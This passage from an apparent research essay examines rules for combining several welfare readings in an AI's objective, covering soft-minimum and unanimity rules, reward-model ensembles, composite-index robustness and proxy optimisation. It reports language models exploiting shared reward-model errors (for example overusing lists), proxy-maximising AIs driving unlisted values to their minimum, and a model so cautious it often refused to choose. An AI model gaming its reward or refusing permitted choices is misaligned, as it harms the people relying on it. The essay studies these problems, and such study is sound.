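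Both methods depend on the limit θ. If the true reward lies outside the limit, the worst-case result can be as bad as under ordinary training. If the developers set the limit too wide, the agent stays safe but gives up more reward than it needs to.

### Safety and speed as separate goals

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, gave agents two goals, completing a task and avoiding side effects, neither of which was an estimate of the other. A hidden score combined the two to measure overall performance. In one task, the agent carried bottles that it might drop and break. A second task was the same except that the agent could pick up dropped bottles. In a third, it could take a short cut through doors, ideally closing them behind it. In the fourth, based on the puzzle game Sokoban, it had to move a box without pushing it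 into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently.

The researchers compared several ways of combining the two goals:

- a plain sum
- a threshold rule, which first brings the safety goal up to a set level and then maximises the task
- an exponential function, which ranks options exactly as the soft minimum does
- an exponential-log function, which treats losses in the same way but lets gains keep counting, at a slowly decreasing rate.

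Each agent trained for 5,000 attempts, and the researchers repeated the whole process 100 times. The table shows average hidden scores during training, where higher is better.

| Task | Plain sum | Threshold | Exponential (soft minimum) | Exponential-log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 6.5 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 28.8 | 27.1 | 16.4 | 28.0 |
| Doors | −0.5 | 3.9 | −9.3 | 4.4 |
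| Sokoban | −15.0 | 10.8 | 5.3 | −10.3 |

The soft minimum did worst of the four on two tasks and second best on the other two. The exponential-log function was best on two tasks, close to the best on a third, and very poor at Sokoban. It was the best of four new functions that the researchers designed and tried on these same tasks, so the comparison probably makes it look slightly better than it is.

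Most of the advantage of the exponential-log function over the threshold rule came from faster learning. After training, the two had the same scores for breakable bottles and doors and almost the same for unbreakable bottles. During exploration, an agent with a threshold sometimes stopped making progress because it found that every way of finishing the task carried too much risk to the safety goal. The exponential-log function always gave the task some weight. To check that smoothness was the cause, the researchers rounded the scores into coarse steps before applying the function. In the breakable-bottles task, rounding the safety score this way cut the result from 6.6 to 1.4.

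In Sokoban, the exponential-log function averaged 4.36 after training, compared with 40 for the threshold rule. A safe solution scored 40 and pushing the box into the corner scored −4, so the average is consistent with the agent being safe in 19% of runs. Multiplying the safety penalty by ten raised the average to 40. How cautious a soft rule is depends on the scale of the scores, and here the wrong scale led to an irreversible mistake in most runs.

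With the safety penalty multiplied by 100, even the plain sum matched or nearly matched the best agents on all four tasks after training. The researchers knew this only because they could see the hidden score, a check that someone choosing a weight in advance wouldn't have. Still, the result means these experiments can't show that a worst-case or soft-minimum rule is better than a sum with well-chosen weights.

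The results also depended on where the rule was applied. For each goal, the agents kept a running estimate of the total reward that would follow from each action, and the main experiments applied the functions to these totals. In an earlier version of the work, Smith and colleagues also applied the functions to each reward as it arrived. This made the agents react more strongly to rare, large penalties than to frequent small ones. The advantage in the breakable-bottles task disappeared, and the exponential-log agent did much worse than the threshold agent in the doors task.

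A last experiment compared the exponential-log function with an exponential reward from earlier research. That reward differs only by a constant from the exponential function in the table, and the two led to identical behaviour in a check. Agents had to collect food and drink, which ran down over time. An agent that maximised the plain sum settled on one of the two resources, while the exponential-log and exponential agents balanced them. The researchers then added gold, which never ran down. When a step on the gold square yielded as much as a step on the food square, both balancing agents almost ignored it. When gold yielded 16 times as much, the exponential-log agent spent 258 of its last 5,000 steps collecting it, compared with 40 for the exponential agent, and gave up a little food and drink.

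This is a drawback of the exponential function's ceiling when nothing is in danger. An AI that applied such a function to readings of welfare would protect people well against losses but make little effort to cure a disease if every reading were already high.

### The worst-off group of raters

In the next case, the objectives were the preferences of different groups of people. Developers usually ask raters to compare pairs of answers, then train a *reward model*, a second system that predicts the raters' choices, and use its scores to train the language model. If 90% of raters prefer detailed answers and 10% prefer short ones, a single reward model mostly learns to favour detail, and the resulting language model does little for the minority.

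Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed grouping raters by their preferences, training a reward model for each group, and then training the language model to maximise the satisfaction of the least satisfied group. They tested this on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and on Tulu 2, a larger open model with 7 billion parameters. They report that, compared with ordinary training, the method raised the rate at which answers beat alternatives by more than 16% on average and by more than 33% for minority groups, with no loss for the majority.

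Whether the worst-off group can gain without anyone else losing may depend on what the groups want. In the GPT-2 experiment, one group liked positive film reviews and the other liked short ones. A review can be both, so a language model could satisfy both groups. If one group wanted what the other disliked, any gain for the minority would make the majority worse off.

Like the worst-case rule for readings, the method needs a common scale, because a group whose scores happen to be low would look dissatisfied whatever the language model did. The researchers can ask the raters in each group how often they prefer the new answers, a check that isn't available when comparing readings of welfare.

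### Are recent models cautious anyway?

The agents and language models in these experiments are small by the standards of 2026, and more capable models might behave cautiously without special training. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested this for gambles. In its basic task, a model chooses between a 50% chance of winning 20 tokens and a certain amount between 5 and 15 tokens, and each choice is repeated 50 times. A model that maximises the average should switch to the certain amount at about 10. A model that considered only the worst outcome would always take the certain amount, because the gamble may pay nothing.

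OpenAI's full-size models have moved towards the average. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which Mikaelson and colleagues count as perfectly neutral towards risk. Many leading models also responded only to the numbers, whether the stakes were money, computer chips or legal constraints. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and more sensitive to context, and Claude Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose.

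These tests involve even odds of winning one kind of reward, so they don't show how a model would treat several readings of welfare. The researchers also warn that the answers may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own. Still, the results give developers a reason not to expect worst-case caution from a new model by default. If most leading models compute averages when they face uncertainty, a developer who wants an AI to protect the lowest reading will have to build that in and test whether it works.

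### Errors that every candidate shares

Maximising the lowest of several scores protects people only if at least one score is low when something is going wrong. The clearest tests of this come from *reward-model ensembles*, in which developers train several reward models and combine their scores. Each model is an estimate of what the raters really prefer.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, varying only their random starting points. A much larger reward model stood in for the true preferences, so the researchers could see when a language model was exploiting mistakes in the smaller ones. They tried two cautious rules. The worst-case rule scored each answer by the lowest of the five scores. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation took the average of the five scores and subtracted a penalty proportional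 to their variance. The soft minimum does nearly the same as this second rule when the scores are close together.

In one method, the language model writes many answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Both cautious rules almost eliminated the decline in quality that comes from searching too much, and they improved performance by up to 70%. In full reinforcement learning, where the language model itself changes in response to the scores, the rules always reduced the problem. They prevented it completely, without any loss of performance, when the researchers added a small penalty for moving too far from the original model. Early stopping did less well for Karwowski and colleagues, whose agents lost a good deal of reward. One likely reason is that five reward models trained on the same data mostly agree, so the lowest score is seldom far from the others.

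Similar models are also likely to make the same mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained ensembles of reward models for tasks such as summarising text and giving helpful answers. Reward models that were about equally accurate on familiar data could score a language model's answers very differently after it had been trained on one of them. Combining reward models helped, and it helped more when they had gone through separate *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, than when they differed only in the shorter final stage. But neither kind of ensemble solved the problem. When the goal was helpfulness, for instance, the language model learned to write more and more of its answers as lists, because every reward model in the ensemble overrated lists.

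Errors that reward models share do more damage than independent ones. Suppose each of five reward models overrates 10% of bad answers. If their errors are independent, all five overrate only one bad answer in 100,000, so the lowest score is almost always a good warning. But if half of each model's errors come from a common weakness, such as overrating answers that contain lists, all five overrate at least 5% of bad answers. A language model that considers 1,000 bad answers will then find about 50 that every reward model overrates, and adding five more reward models with the same weakness would not bring that number below 50.

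Training also makes shared errors more common than they were in the data. The cautious rule gives an answer a low score if any reward model does, so training discourages answers that only some of the reward models overrate and pushes the language model towards answers that all of them overrate.

Later evidence suggests that using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors, but so did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The study tested language models answering questions, not reward models in an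 ensemble, so it supports Eisenstein and colleagues' finding only indirectly. It also suggests that shared errors will not disappear as models improve.

The number of welfare readings therefore matters less than whether they can go wrong separately. An AI might use a single model of human behaviour to forecast felt pleasure, life satisfaction and a list of goods. If that model underestimates how lonely people become when they spend most of the day on immersive entertainment, all three forecasts will be too high, including the lowest. Forecasts from separately built models, or from small trials with real people, would make the lowest reading more likely to reflect the harm.

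## Does requiring agreement leave almost nothing an AI may do?

Readings that can go wrong separately protect people better, but they also agree less often, so each one developers add can lead the unanimity rule to block more changes. Critics object that an AI under this rule could do almost nothing, because almost every large change makes life worse in some respect. In the running example, the rule blocks the education programme, which has the highest average of the five options, because it lowers pleasure by one point.

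### How often would a random change pass?

Suppose a change is equally likely to raise or lower each reading, and the readings move independently. The probability that all k readings rise is then 1/2^k, which is 1 in 8 for three readings and 1 in 512 for nine.

Independence is a pessimistic assumption, because readings of welfare usually move together. Suppose instead that the changes follow a joint normal distribution, the bell curve extended to several quantities, and that every pair of readings has a correlation of one half. The probability that all k readings rise is then 1/(k + 1). To see why, draw k + 1 independent numbers, Z₀ to Zₖ, from the same bell curve, and let the change in reading i be Zᵢ − Z₀. Any two changes have a correlation of one half, because they share Z₀, which supplies half the variance of each. All k changes are positive exactly when Z₀ is the smallest of the k +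 1 numbers, and each number is equally likely to be the smallest.

| Number of readings | Independent readings | Correlation of one half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 3 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 4 |
| 9 | 1 in 512 | 1 in 10 |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 1 in 21 |

An AI can search for a change that passes instead of taking whichever one comes along. If it considers 1,000 independent options and each has a 1 in 512 chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (511/512)^1000, or about 86%. If the readings have a correlation of one half, about 100 of the 1,000 would pass. Searching becomes harder as the number of independent readings grows. With 20, an AI would need about two million options to have the same 86% chance.

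With nine independent readings, an option that passes raises each reading by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, where a standard deviation is the typical size of a change. The option with the highest average among all 1,000 would raise them by about 1.1. So when at least one option passes, requiring agreement gives up roughly a quarter of the possible gain. But in about half of the passing options, at least one reading rises by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so a small forecasting error could turn that gain into a loss.

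These sums are also based on a fixed supply of options. In practice, changes that raise welfare on every reading become scarcer as an AI carries them out. Eventually only trade-offs remain, and the rule permits no further changes.

### How often do real indicators agree?

Published data on countries give a rough idea of how often different indicators agree. In *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (2009), later published as *Composite Indices* (2013), Foster, McGillivray and Seth counted how often one country does at least as well as another on every component of an index. Such a comparison is *fully robust*, meaning that no choice of weights can reverse the two countries' order.

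The main example is the Human Development Index, which at the time was an ordinary average of scores for health, education and income. In the 2004 data for 177 countries, 10,875 of the 15,576 pairs of countries (69.8%) were fully robust. In the 1998 data, the share was 73.2%.

The unanimity rule would permit about 35% of changes, not 70%, if an AI moved a country from one set of scores to another picked at random. Such a move is as likely to lower the scores as to raise them, so about 35% of moves would improve every component, 35% would worsen every component, and 30% would have mixed effects. The 35% is still well above the 12.5% that we would expect from three independent readings.

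The share drops sharply for indices with more varied components. The table compares the Human Development Index with the Index of Economic Freedom and the Environmental Performance Index. The Index of Economic Freedom, from the Heritage Foundation and the *Wall Street Journal*, has ten components. The Environmental Performance Index, from Yale, Columbia and partners, groups the same data into two, six or ten components. The last two columns give the shares that the formulas above predict, doubled because either country in a pair may be the better one.

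| Index | Components | Fully robust pairs | If independent | If correlation is one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development, 2004 | 3 | 69.8% | 25% | 50% |
| Environmental Performance | 2 | 47.4% | 50% | 67% |
| Environmental Performance | 6 | 4.2% | 3.1% | 29% |
| Environmental Performance | 10 | 1.5% | 0.2% | 18% |
| Economic Freedom | 10 | 6.5% | 0.2% | 18% |

The environmental components behave almost as if they were independent, while those of human development agree more often than a correlation of one half would predict. Foster and colleagues prove that adding components lowers the share of robust pairs only when the new components disagree with the old ones. Entering the same component twice and splitting its weight between the copies leaves the share unchanged. Foster and colleagues measure agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two components rank in the same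 order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. With two components, the share of robust pairs is exactly (tau + 1)/2. With more, the same formula applied to the lowest tau between any two components gives an upper limit. In the 2004 data the lowest tau was 0.55, between health and education, so at most 78% of pairs could have been robust.

A reading that can sound a separate alarm will therefore also block more changes, while one that nearly duplicates another hardly ever blocks anything.

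The overall figure for human development also makes agreement look more common than it is among similar countries, because it includes many easy comparisons between rich and poor ones. Among the top ten countries, only 4 of 45 pairs were fully robust. Australia led Sweden by 0.006 on the index and beat it on all three components. Ireland led Canada by the same margin but had a lower score for health. An AI choosing among several decent options would more often face comparisons like these.

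Changes within one country are closer still to what an AI would have to judge. In *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness*, Seth and McGillivray (2016) found that more than two thirds of countries' gains on the Human Development Index between 1980 and 2013 did not hold under all the alternative weights they chose. The unanimity rule would have rejected at least as many, because it requires agreement under every possible weighting. This is a serious point in favour of the objection, since most people would call many of those gains progress. But an AI would try to choose changes that raise all three components, and nobody had selected these changes that way.

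### A unanimity rule for one person's choices

Economists have used a rule of this kind to judge a single person's welfare, with her choices in different situations in place of readings. They usually infer what is good for people from what they choose, but this method fails when the same person chooses differently for reasons that seem irrelevant. Workplace pensions are a standard example. A worker may stay at whichever contribution rate her employer enrols her at, whether 3% or 6% of pay, even though she is free to switch to the other.

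Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose that one option is better for a person than another only if she never chooses the other when both are available. The worker has chosen both 3% and 6%, so neither counts as better than the other. If she never picks zero when 3% is on offer, whatever the starting rate, then 3% is better than zero. The criterion cannot rank options in a circle, because if each of three options beat the next, a person offered all three could not choose any of them.

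When the criterion cannot settle whether a change helps, it can still limit how much the change is worth. Suppose an employer raises the starting rate, and a worker's choices imply that this is worth $50 to her in one situation and $300 in another. A payment above $300 would be better for her than the change, and a payment below $50 would be worse. Both ends of the range are positive, so the change helps her. If the range ran from −$100 to $300, the criterion would not settle whether it helps.

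Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015) worked out such bounds for American pension plans in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*. They considered four explanations of why workers stick with the default: the trouble of opting out, procrastination, inattention, and a tendency to treat the default as a starting point for their decision. The best default, the size of the gains and the width of the bounds all depended on the explanation and on which choices counted as evidence of what is good for the worker.

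Critics say the criterion decides too little. Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, point out that the ranking is usually coarse and becomes coarser as economists observe more behaviour. A new observation can show that someone sometimes picks the supposedly worse option, but it can't undo her earlier choices. Bernheim and Rangel propose leaving out choices that rest on a misunderstanding. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look the wrong way and step into traffic, which doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car. With fewer choices to satisfy, the criterion ranks more options. But someone has to decide which choices are mistakes, and the less obvious the mistake, the more the result depends on that person's judgment.

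The unanimity rule has the same problem, since each extra reading can shorten the list of permitted changes but never lengthen it. The pension study suggests, however, that an adviser can still have something to say when the readings disagree widely. For each blocked change, an AI could report the range of possible effects, such as −1 to 5 points for the education programme, and people could judge whether the possible gain was worth the risk of a loss.

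### Is doing nothing neutral?

When two options are unranked, the unanimity rule gives no reason to prefer either, so an AI needs a further principle to justify staying with the baseline. The economist Truman Bewley supplied one in *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986). His *inertia* assumption is that people who are unsure of the probabilities keep what they have unless an alternative is better under every probability distribution they take seriously.

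Suppose someone holds a ticket for the earlier $100 bet on an urn in which 40% to 60% of the balls may be red, so its expected value is between $40 and $60. If a buyer offers her $45, under the worst-case rule she sells, since $45 beats $40. Under Bewley's inertia she keeps the ticket, because $45 is not better if the true share is 60%. But if she had started with $45 and been offered the ticket at that price, she would have kept the money, also under inertia. Although her beliefs are the same in both cases, what she ends up with depends on what she had at the start.

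The same happens with the education programme. The rule blocks it because it would lower pleasure. But if the programme already existed, the rule would block its abolition, because satisfaction would fall from 7 to 5 and the score on the list of goods from 10 to 5. An AI following the rule would therefore protect the programme in a country that already had it and prevent it in one that didn't, even if people in both had identical needs.

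In *Laws of Fear*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2005) makes a related criticism of the precautionary principle. In its strong form, the principle requires governments to regulate any activity that might cause harm, even without proof. Sunstein argues that it gives no guidance because regulating and not regulating both carry risks. Strict tests for new drugs protect patients from dangerous medicines but keep useful medicines from other patients. A ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal. Taken literally, the principle forbids both the policy and its absence. He thinks it seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

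For an AI, this means inaction needs the same scrutiny as action. Doing nothing leaves existing illness, loneliness and poverty in place, and the people who suffer from them lose something when the AI refuses to help. If the status quo had to be better than the education programme on every reading of welfare, it would fail the test too.

There are still reasons to treat the two differently. People have made plans around the present state of affairs, and they helped create it. When an AI imposes a disputed trade-off, it takes a decision that people might have wanted to make themselves. Waiting also gives them time to learn more, though how much that matters depends on whether they can reverse the change. If equal weights are right, the education programme would raise welfare by 2 points a year, so a year's delay loses 2 points once. If only pleasure matters, starting the programme by mistake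 loses 1 point every year until someone ends it. When people can end it after a year, the two mistakes lose similar amounts of welfare, and there is little reason to favour inaction. When nobody can ever end it, the mistaken start has the larger total loss from the third year on, and waiting makes sense. Sunstein also keeps a narrower form of precaution, for catastrophic risks whose probabilities are unknown.

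An AI could also pass blocked changes to people instead of dropping them. Wang proposes something close to this, an AI with several reward models that weigh the same objectives slightly differently. It acts if the models all agree and treats the choice as a hard one if they conflict. Wang warns that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its passenger would defeat its own purpose and could cause accidents. Going by the figures for countries, an AI that compared 1,000 pairs of options would find no agreed winner, and so need a person to decide, in about 300 of them if the options were as varied as the world's countries, and in about 910 if they were as similar as the top ten.

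### Bundling changes

Two changes that each fail the agreement requirement may meet it when combined. The entertainment changes the three readings by +4, +1 and −2, and the education programme changes them by −1, +2 and +5. If the effects added up, doing both would raise every reading by 3, which beats better primary care. People can't spend most of the day on entertainment and also follow a demanding course, so a half-sized version of each is more realistic and would raise every reading by 1.5.

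Combining policy changes can make agreement much more common. Suppose an AI can adjust several policies up or down, that the effects of small adjustments add, and that each reading responds to the policies in a random direction. A formula that J. G. Wendel proved in 1962 gives the chance that some combination raises every reading. With nine readings, the chance is 0.4% for one policy, 14% for three, 64% for five and 100% for nine. A low pass rate for single changes therefore understates what an AI could do if it can combine them.

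But a bundle can pass even if it contains a harmful change. Better primary care, quieter streets and the entertainment together change the readings by +5.5, +2.5 and +0.5, so the bundle passes. Without the entertainment, the list of goods would rise by 2.5 instead of 0.5. One safeguard is to drop any part of a bundle if removing it would raise at least one reading, but this also breaks up the pairing of entertainment with education, since each lowers a reading that the other raises.

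A better safeguard is to make all the changes that pass on their own first, then consider bundles of whatever is left. Primary care and quieter streets would go ahead, so they could no longer be used to offset the entertainment. The education programme could still offset it, but the two would have to start and stop together. Otherwise, if the education programme collapsed a year later, people would be left with the entertainment alone.

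A bundle can also spread gains and losses unevenly. If half the population got the entertainment and the other half the education programme, the average score would be 6.5 on every reading. The rule would permit this, although the first group would score only 3 on the list of goods. Applying the rule to each group separately would prevent that, but it would also permit fewer changes.

### Tolerating small losses

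The rule could allow a reading to fall a little if the others gain. Suppose nine independent readings change by normally distributed amounts with mean zero. If no reading may fall, 1 change in 512 passes. If each may fall by up to a tenth of a standard deviation, about 1 in 257 passes, rising to about 1 in 28 for half a standard deviation and about 1 in 5 for a full one. Some of the changes that pass lower every reading slightly, so the AI would also need a second test, such as a rise in the average.

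Small losses add up when an AI makes many changes. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in a later paper on rank robustness, help to explain why this is hard to avoid. Adapting a result of Bewley's, they list four conditions for a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked:

- It is consistent, so that if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.
- It ranks x above y whenever x is higher on every component.
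- Mixing both options with the same third option does not change their order.
- Its verdicts do not jump suddenly when scores change by a tiny amount.

They prove that any ranking that meets all four conditions must come from agreement across some set of weightings. A fixed tolerance does not correspond to any such set. With one, ten changes that each reduce pleasure by half a point could all pass, even though the AI would reject the ten together. Developers who want a more permissive rule without this inconsistency have to shrink the set of weightings.

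Foster and colleagues offer a way to measure how far the set has to shrink. Let A be the average gain under the initial weights and B the largest loss on any single component. Their robustness level is

r = A / (A + B).

The level r is 1 when nothing falls and close to 0 when a tiny average gain comes with a large loss. At level r, the verdict holds for every weighting that keeps a share 1 − r of the weight in its initial proportions, wherever the rest goes. Compared with the status quo, the education programme has an average gain of 2 and a largest loss of 1, so r is 67%. The entertainment has an average gain of 1 and a largest loss of 2, so r is 33%. Developers who required at least 50% would accept changes whose average gain is at least as large as their worst loss, so they would permit the education programme and block the entertainment.

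In the Human Development data, about 92% of pairs reach a robustness level of at least 25%, while 70% are fully robust. Among the top ten countries, 20 of the 45 pairs reach 25%, while 4 are fully robust. A modest relaxation therefore helps most where options are similar and the strict rule ranks few pairs.

In the journal version of their study, Seth and McGillivray (2018) recommend something similar, that people agree on a minimum and a maximum weight for each component. They argue that putting all the weight on one component defeats the purpose of using several. If each of three readings must get between one sixth and one half of the weight, an AI has to check only six extreme weightings. The education programme raises the weighted average by at least 1 point under all six. The entertainment leaves the average unchanged under the least favourable one, which puts half the weight on the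 list of goods and a third on satisfaction.

Whether we should exclude extreme weightings depends on why we have several readings. If welfare really has several parts, we can exclude weightings that ignore all but one of them. But if one reading is correct and the others only tend to accompany it, the weighting that counts only that reading is the true one, and an AI that excluded it could reduce true welfare with every change it made. If pleasure were the correct reading, for example, the AI could lower it by a point again and again, as long as satisfaction and the list of goods rose enough each time to make up for it. A floor below which no reading may fall would limit the damage, but an AI that reached the floor would again be under a strict rule against lowering that reading.

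### Applying the rule only where readings diverge

The readings don't conflict in most everyday decisions, so perhaps an AI should follow the unanimity rule only when they do. Armstrong thinks that a good time for an AI to become conservative is when a concept splinters, partly because a general level of caution is hard to calibrate. His divergence measure, which compares the best scores on each reading with the best score that a single option can reach, could determine when the rule applies. He suggests that the AI treat the reward as significantly splintered once the measure passes some threshold.

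In the running example, the gap was zero until the entertainment and the education programme became available, when it rose to 8.67 − 7 = 1.67. With a threshold of, say, 0.5, the AI would first maximise the equal-weight average and choose primary care, which raises every reading. Once the two new options appeared, it would switch to the unanimity rule, which permits only primary care and quieter streets.

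The measure also limits what can go wrong below the threshold. If x is the option with the highest weighted average, the gap is

Σ w(r)·[m(r) − r(x)],

where m(r) is the best available score on reading r and w(r) is that reading's weight. None of the terms can be negative, so none can be larger than the whole gap. On any reading, x therefore falls short of the best available score by at most the gap divided by the weight. Doing nothing is one of the available options, so the loss from the status quo can't be larger than that either. With three equally weighted readings and a threshold of 0.2, no reading could fall by more than 0.6 in one decision. A reading with a weight of only 10% could fall by 2 points, so the readings that developers consider least likely get the least protection.

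For the education programme, the limit is 1.67 divided by one third, or 5 points. The programme scores 4 for pleasure, exactly 5 points below the entertainment's 9, and scores highest on the other two readings. Pleasure falls by only 1 point from the status quo, so the limit can be much larger than the real loss, and the threshold will sometimes trigger caution when the real loss is small.

The measure needs a common unit, as any average does, and like range normalisation it depends on the best score the AI could achieve on each reading, which may be extreme. Suppose the AI discovers a drug that scores 10 for pleasure and 0 on everything else. Nobody would choose it, but it raises the best available pleasure score from 9 to 10 and the gap from 1.67 to 2. A powerful AI will know of many such options, so its gap may be above any sensible threshold almost all the time, even when it is only deciding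 on a bus timetable. Developers could measure the gap over only the options relevant to each decision, which would make the timetable routine again. Large changes would still come under the strict rule, and blocking a real improvement does the most harm in those cases.

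## How much depends on which readings are included?

Under the unanimity rule, a single extra reading can block a real improvement. Suppose the developers in the running example add a fourth reading, *living by inherited custom*, on which a life goes well to the extent that a person keeps up the practices of her parents and grandparents. Better primary care lowers this score from 5 to 4, perhaps because clinics displace traditional healers.

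| Option | Inherited custom | Lowest of the first three readings | Lowest of all four | Unanimity rule with three readings | Unanimity rule with four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 5 | 5 | 5 | Baseline | Baseline |
| A: primary care | 4 | 6 | 4 | Permits | Blocks |
| B: entertainment | 2 | 3 | 2 | Blocks | Blocks |
| C: education | 5 | 4 | 4 | Blocks | Blocks |
| D: quieter streets | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | Permits | Permits |

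Quieter streets are now the only change the unanimity rule permits, and the worst-case rule picks them too. Adding a reading can't lengthen the list of permitted changes. It also can't raise the best guaranteed minimum, because the lowest of four scores can't be higher than the lowest of any three of them. Here the minimum drops from 6 to 5.5.

Either set of readings carries a risk. With the four-reading set, people lose half a point of pleasure, half a point of satisfaction and one and a half points on the list of goods if custom has nothing to do with welfare. The three-reading set gives a false guarantee if custom does matter. Primary care would reduce true welfare if custom had more than about 57% of the weight and the other readings shared the rest equally.

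Someone who wanted to stop all change could do so by adding one well-chosen reading. Some ascetic traditions treat pleasure as an obstacle to a good life, so suppose someone adds a reading equal to 10 minus the pleasure score. No change can raise both this reading and pleasure, so the unanimity rule permits no change. The worst-case rule finds no improvement either. The two scores always add up to 10, so the lowest reading can never exceed 5, which the status quo already reaches.

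The soft minimum is less predictable because it averages over the number of readings. At β = 0.3, an AI with the original three readings chooses primary care, which scores 6.30 against 6.15 for the education programme. Adding the custom reading changes the scores to 5.56 for primary care and 5.83 for the education programme, so the AI chooses the education programme. Developers who added this reading to protect custom would have lowered pleasure by one point.

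### When a reading is missing

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a model of what happens when an AI's objective leaves out something people value. The state of the world is a list of attributes, and the AI maximises a *proxy*, a stand-in score that depends on only some of them. The main assumptions are:

- People's true utility rises whenever any attribute rises.
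- Every attribute costs resources, and the AI can reach only states within a fixed budget.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The proxy rises with each attribute it lists, and the AI keeps pushing it towards the highest value it can reach.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that when an AI maximizes a proxy that lists only some of the attributes people care about, and the world settles into a final state, every unlisted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Suppose one unlisted attribute were still above its minimum in that state. Lowering it slightly would free resources that the AI could spend on a listed attribute to raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

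Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the budget limits the sum of their squares to 100. The designers put only the first two in the proxy because these are easier to measure. Suppose the attributes start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, for a total of 16, and none can go below 0. As the AI raises revenue and engagement, it first uses up the spare budget and then takes resources from the other two. The total peaks at 20, when all four attributes equal 5. If the AI continues, the total falls to about 14.1, with about 7.1 for each attribute in the proxy and 0 for the others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell report the same rise and fall in their own version, and the loss eventually appeared whichever pair of attributes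 they put in the proxy.

Taking the minimum doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the designers add diversity to the list and tell the AI to maximise the lowest of the three listed attributes, starting from 5 on all four. The AI can lower community well-being, which is unlisted, and use the freed resources to raise the other three. Because all three listed scores rise, the unanimity rule permits the step and the worst-case rule favours it. The AI can repeat this until the listed attributes reach about 5.8 and well-being reaches 0, by which point the total has fallen from 20 to 17.3. Armstrong illustrates the general point in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021). If an AI's target mentions only world GDP and human survival, no function of those two quantities will make it pursue human happiness.

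The theorem does not show that the final state is worse than the starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which true utility falls as low as one likes, provided the lowest possible value of an unlisted attribute is low enough. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that the lowest values may not be that low. In one of his examples, happiness and beauty share a budget, and an AI that maximises happiness alone ends with 4.25 for happiness and 0 for beauty. That is a loss if both started at 3, but a small gain if both started at 2. He also objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get.

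Neth replaces the earlier condition with a simpler one, that some unlisted attribute is now above its minimum and every reachable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. If this holds, an AI that pushes its proxy to the limit will eventually leave people worse off than they are today. The condition seems plausible for friendship or freedom, since few people would accept a world with neither in exchange for more of everything else. It is much less clear for inherited custom.

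The model is more pessimistic than many real cases warrant, for two reasons. It describes the long run, so an AI that stops early may do a lot of good. It also assumes that lowering an unlisted attribute always frees resources, but some goods help to produce others. An AI that maximises reported satisfaction has a reason to preserve friendship even if friendship is not on its list, as long as lonely people report less satisfaction. That reason would disappear if the AI found a way to keep lonely people satisfied that used fewer resources than preserving friendship.

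### Can people make up for what they left out?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine a remedy in which the AI holds every unlisted attribute constant. Any rise in the proxy is then a rise in true utility, but it is hard for the AI to reliably avoid affecting things that nobody has listed.

Another remedy is to revise the proxy as the AI works. If the AI might lower an unlisted attribute by any amount for a tiny gain on the proxy, the plan with the best worst case is to switch it off immediately. To do better, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the AI wastes nothing, so it lowers an unlisted attribute only when a listed one gains. People can then list the attributes that yield the most extra utility per unit of resources, and change the list before the AI has moved far. In the recommender example, revenue and engagement at first yield three times as much extra utility per unit as the other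 two attributes, so they belong in the proxy. When all four attributes reach 5, they yield the same extra utility per unit, and people should stop the AI. Neth replies that anyone who could do this would already be able to measure every attribute and its contribution to true utility, and would hardly need a proxy.

Knowing that a factor is missing is not enough. A commenter on Armstrong's post *All I know is Goodhart* describes someone who values x + 2y but has only ever seen y at 10, and so has an AI maximise x alone. If x and y share a budget of 20 and x starts at 2, true utility climbs from 22 to 30, then falls to 20 as the AI takes resources from y. Even if she knew that exactly one factor was missing, she could not tell when to stop the AI without knowing how much that factor mattered and how much of the budget was left.

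Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a reason to doubt that a better list of readings would be enough for a very capable AI. They study an AI that knows its environment and finds the best strategy for a fixed score on outcomes. They measure, in bits, how much information the score carries about what the designer really wants, and the designer's instructions must be at least that long. Under their conditions, avoiding catastrophe takes an impractically large number of bits, whether the designer writes the score by hand or the AI learns it from people's choices. The argument also applies to a worst-case rule that takes the lowest of several readings in each outcome, because that rule still gives one fixed score per outcome.

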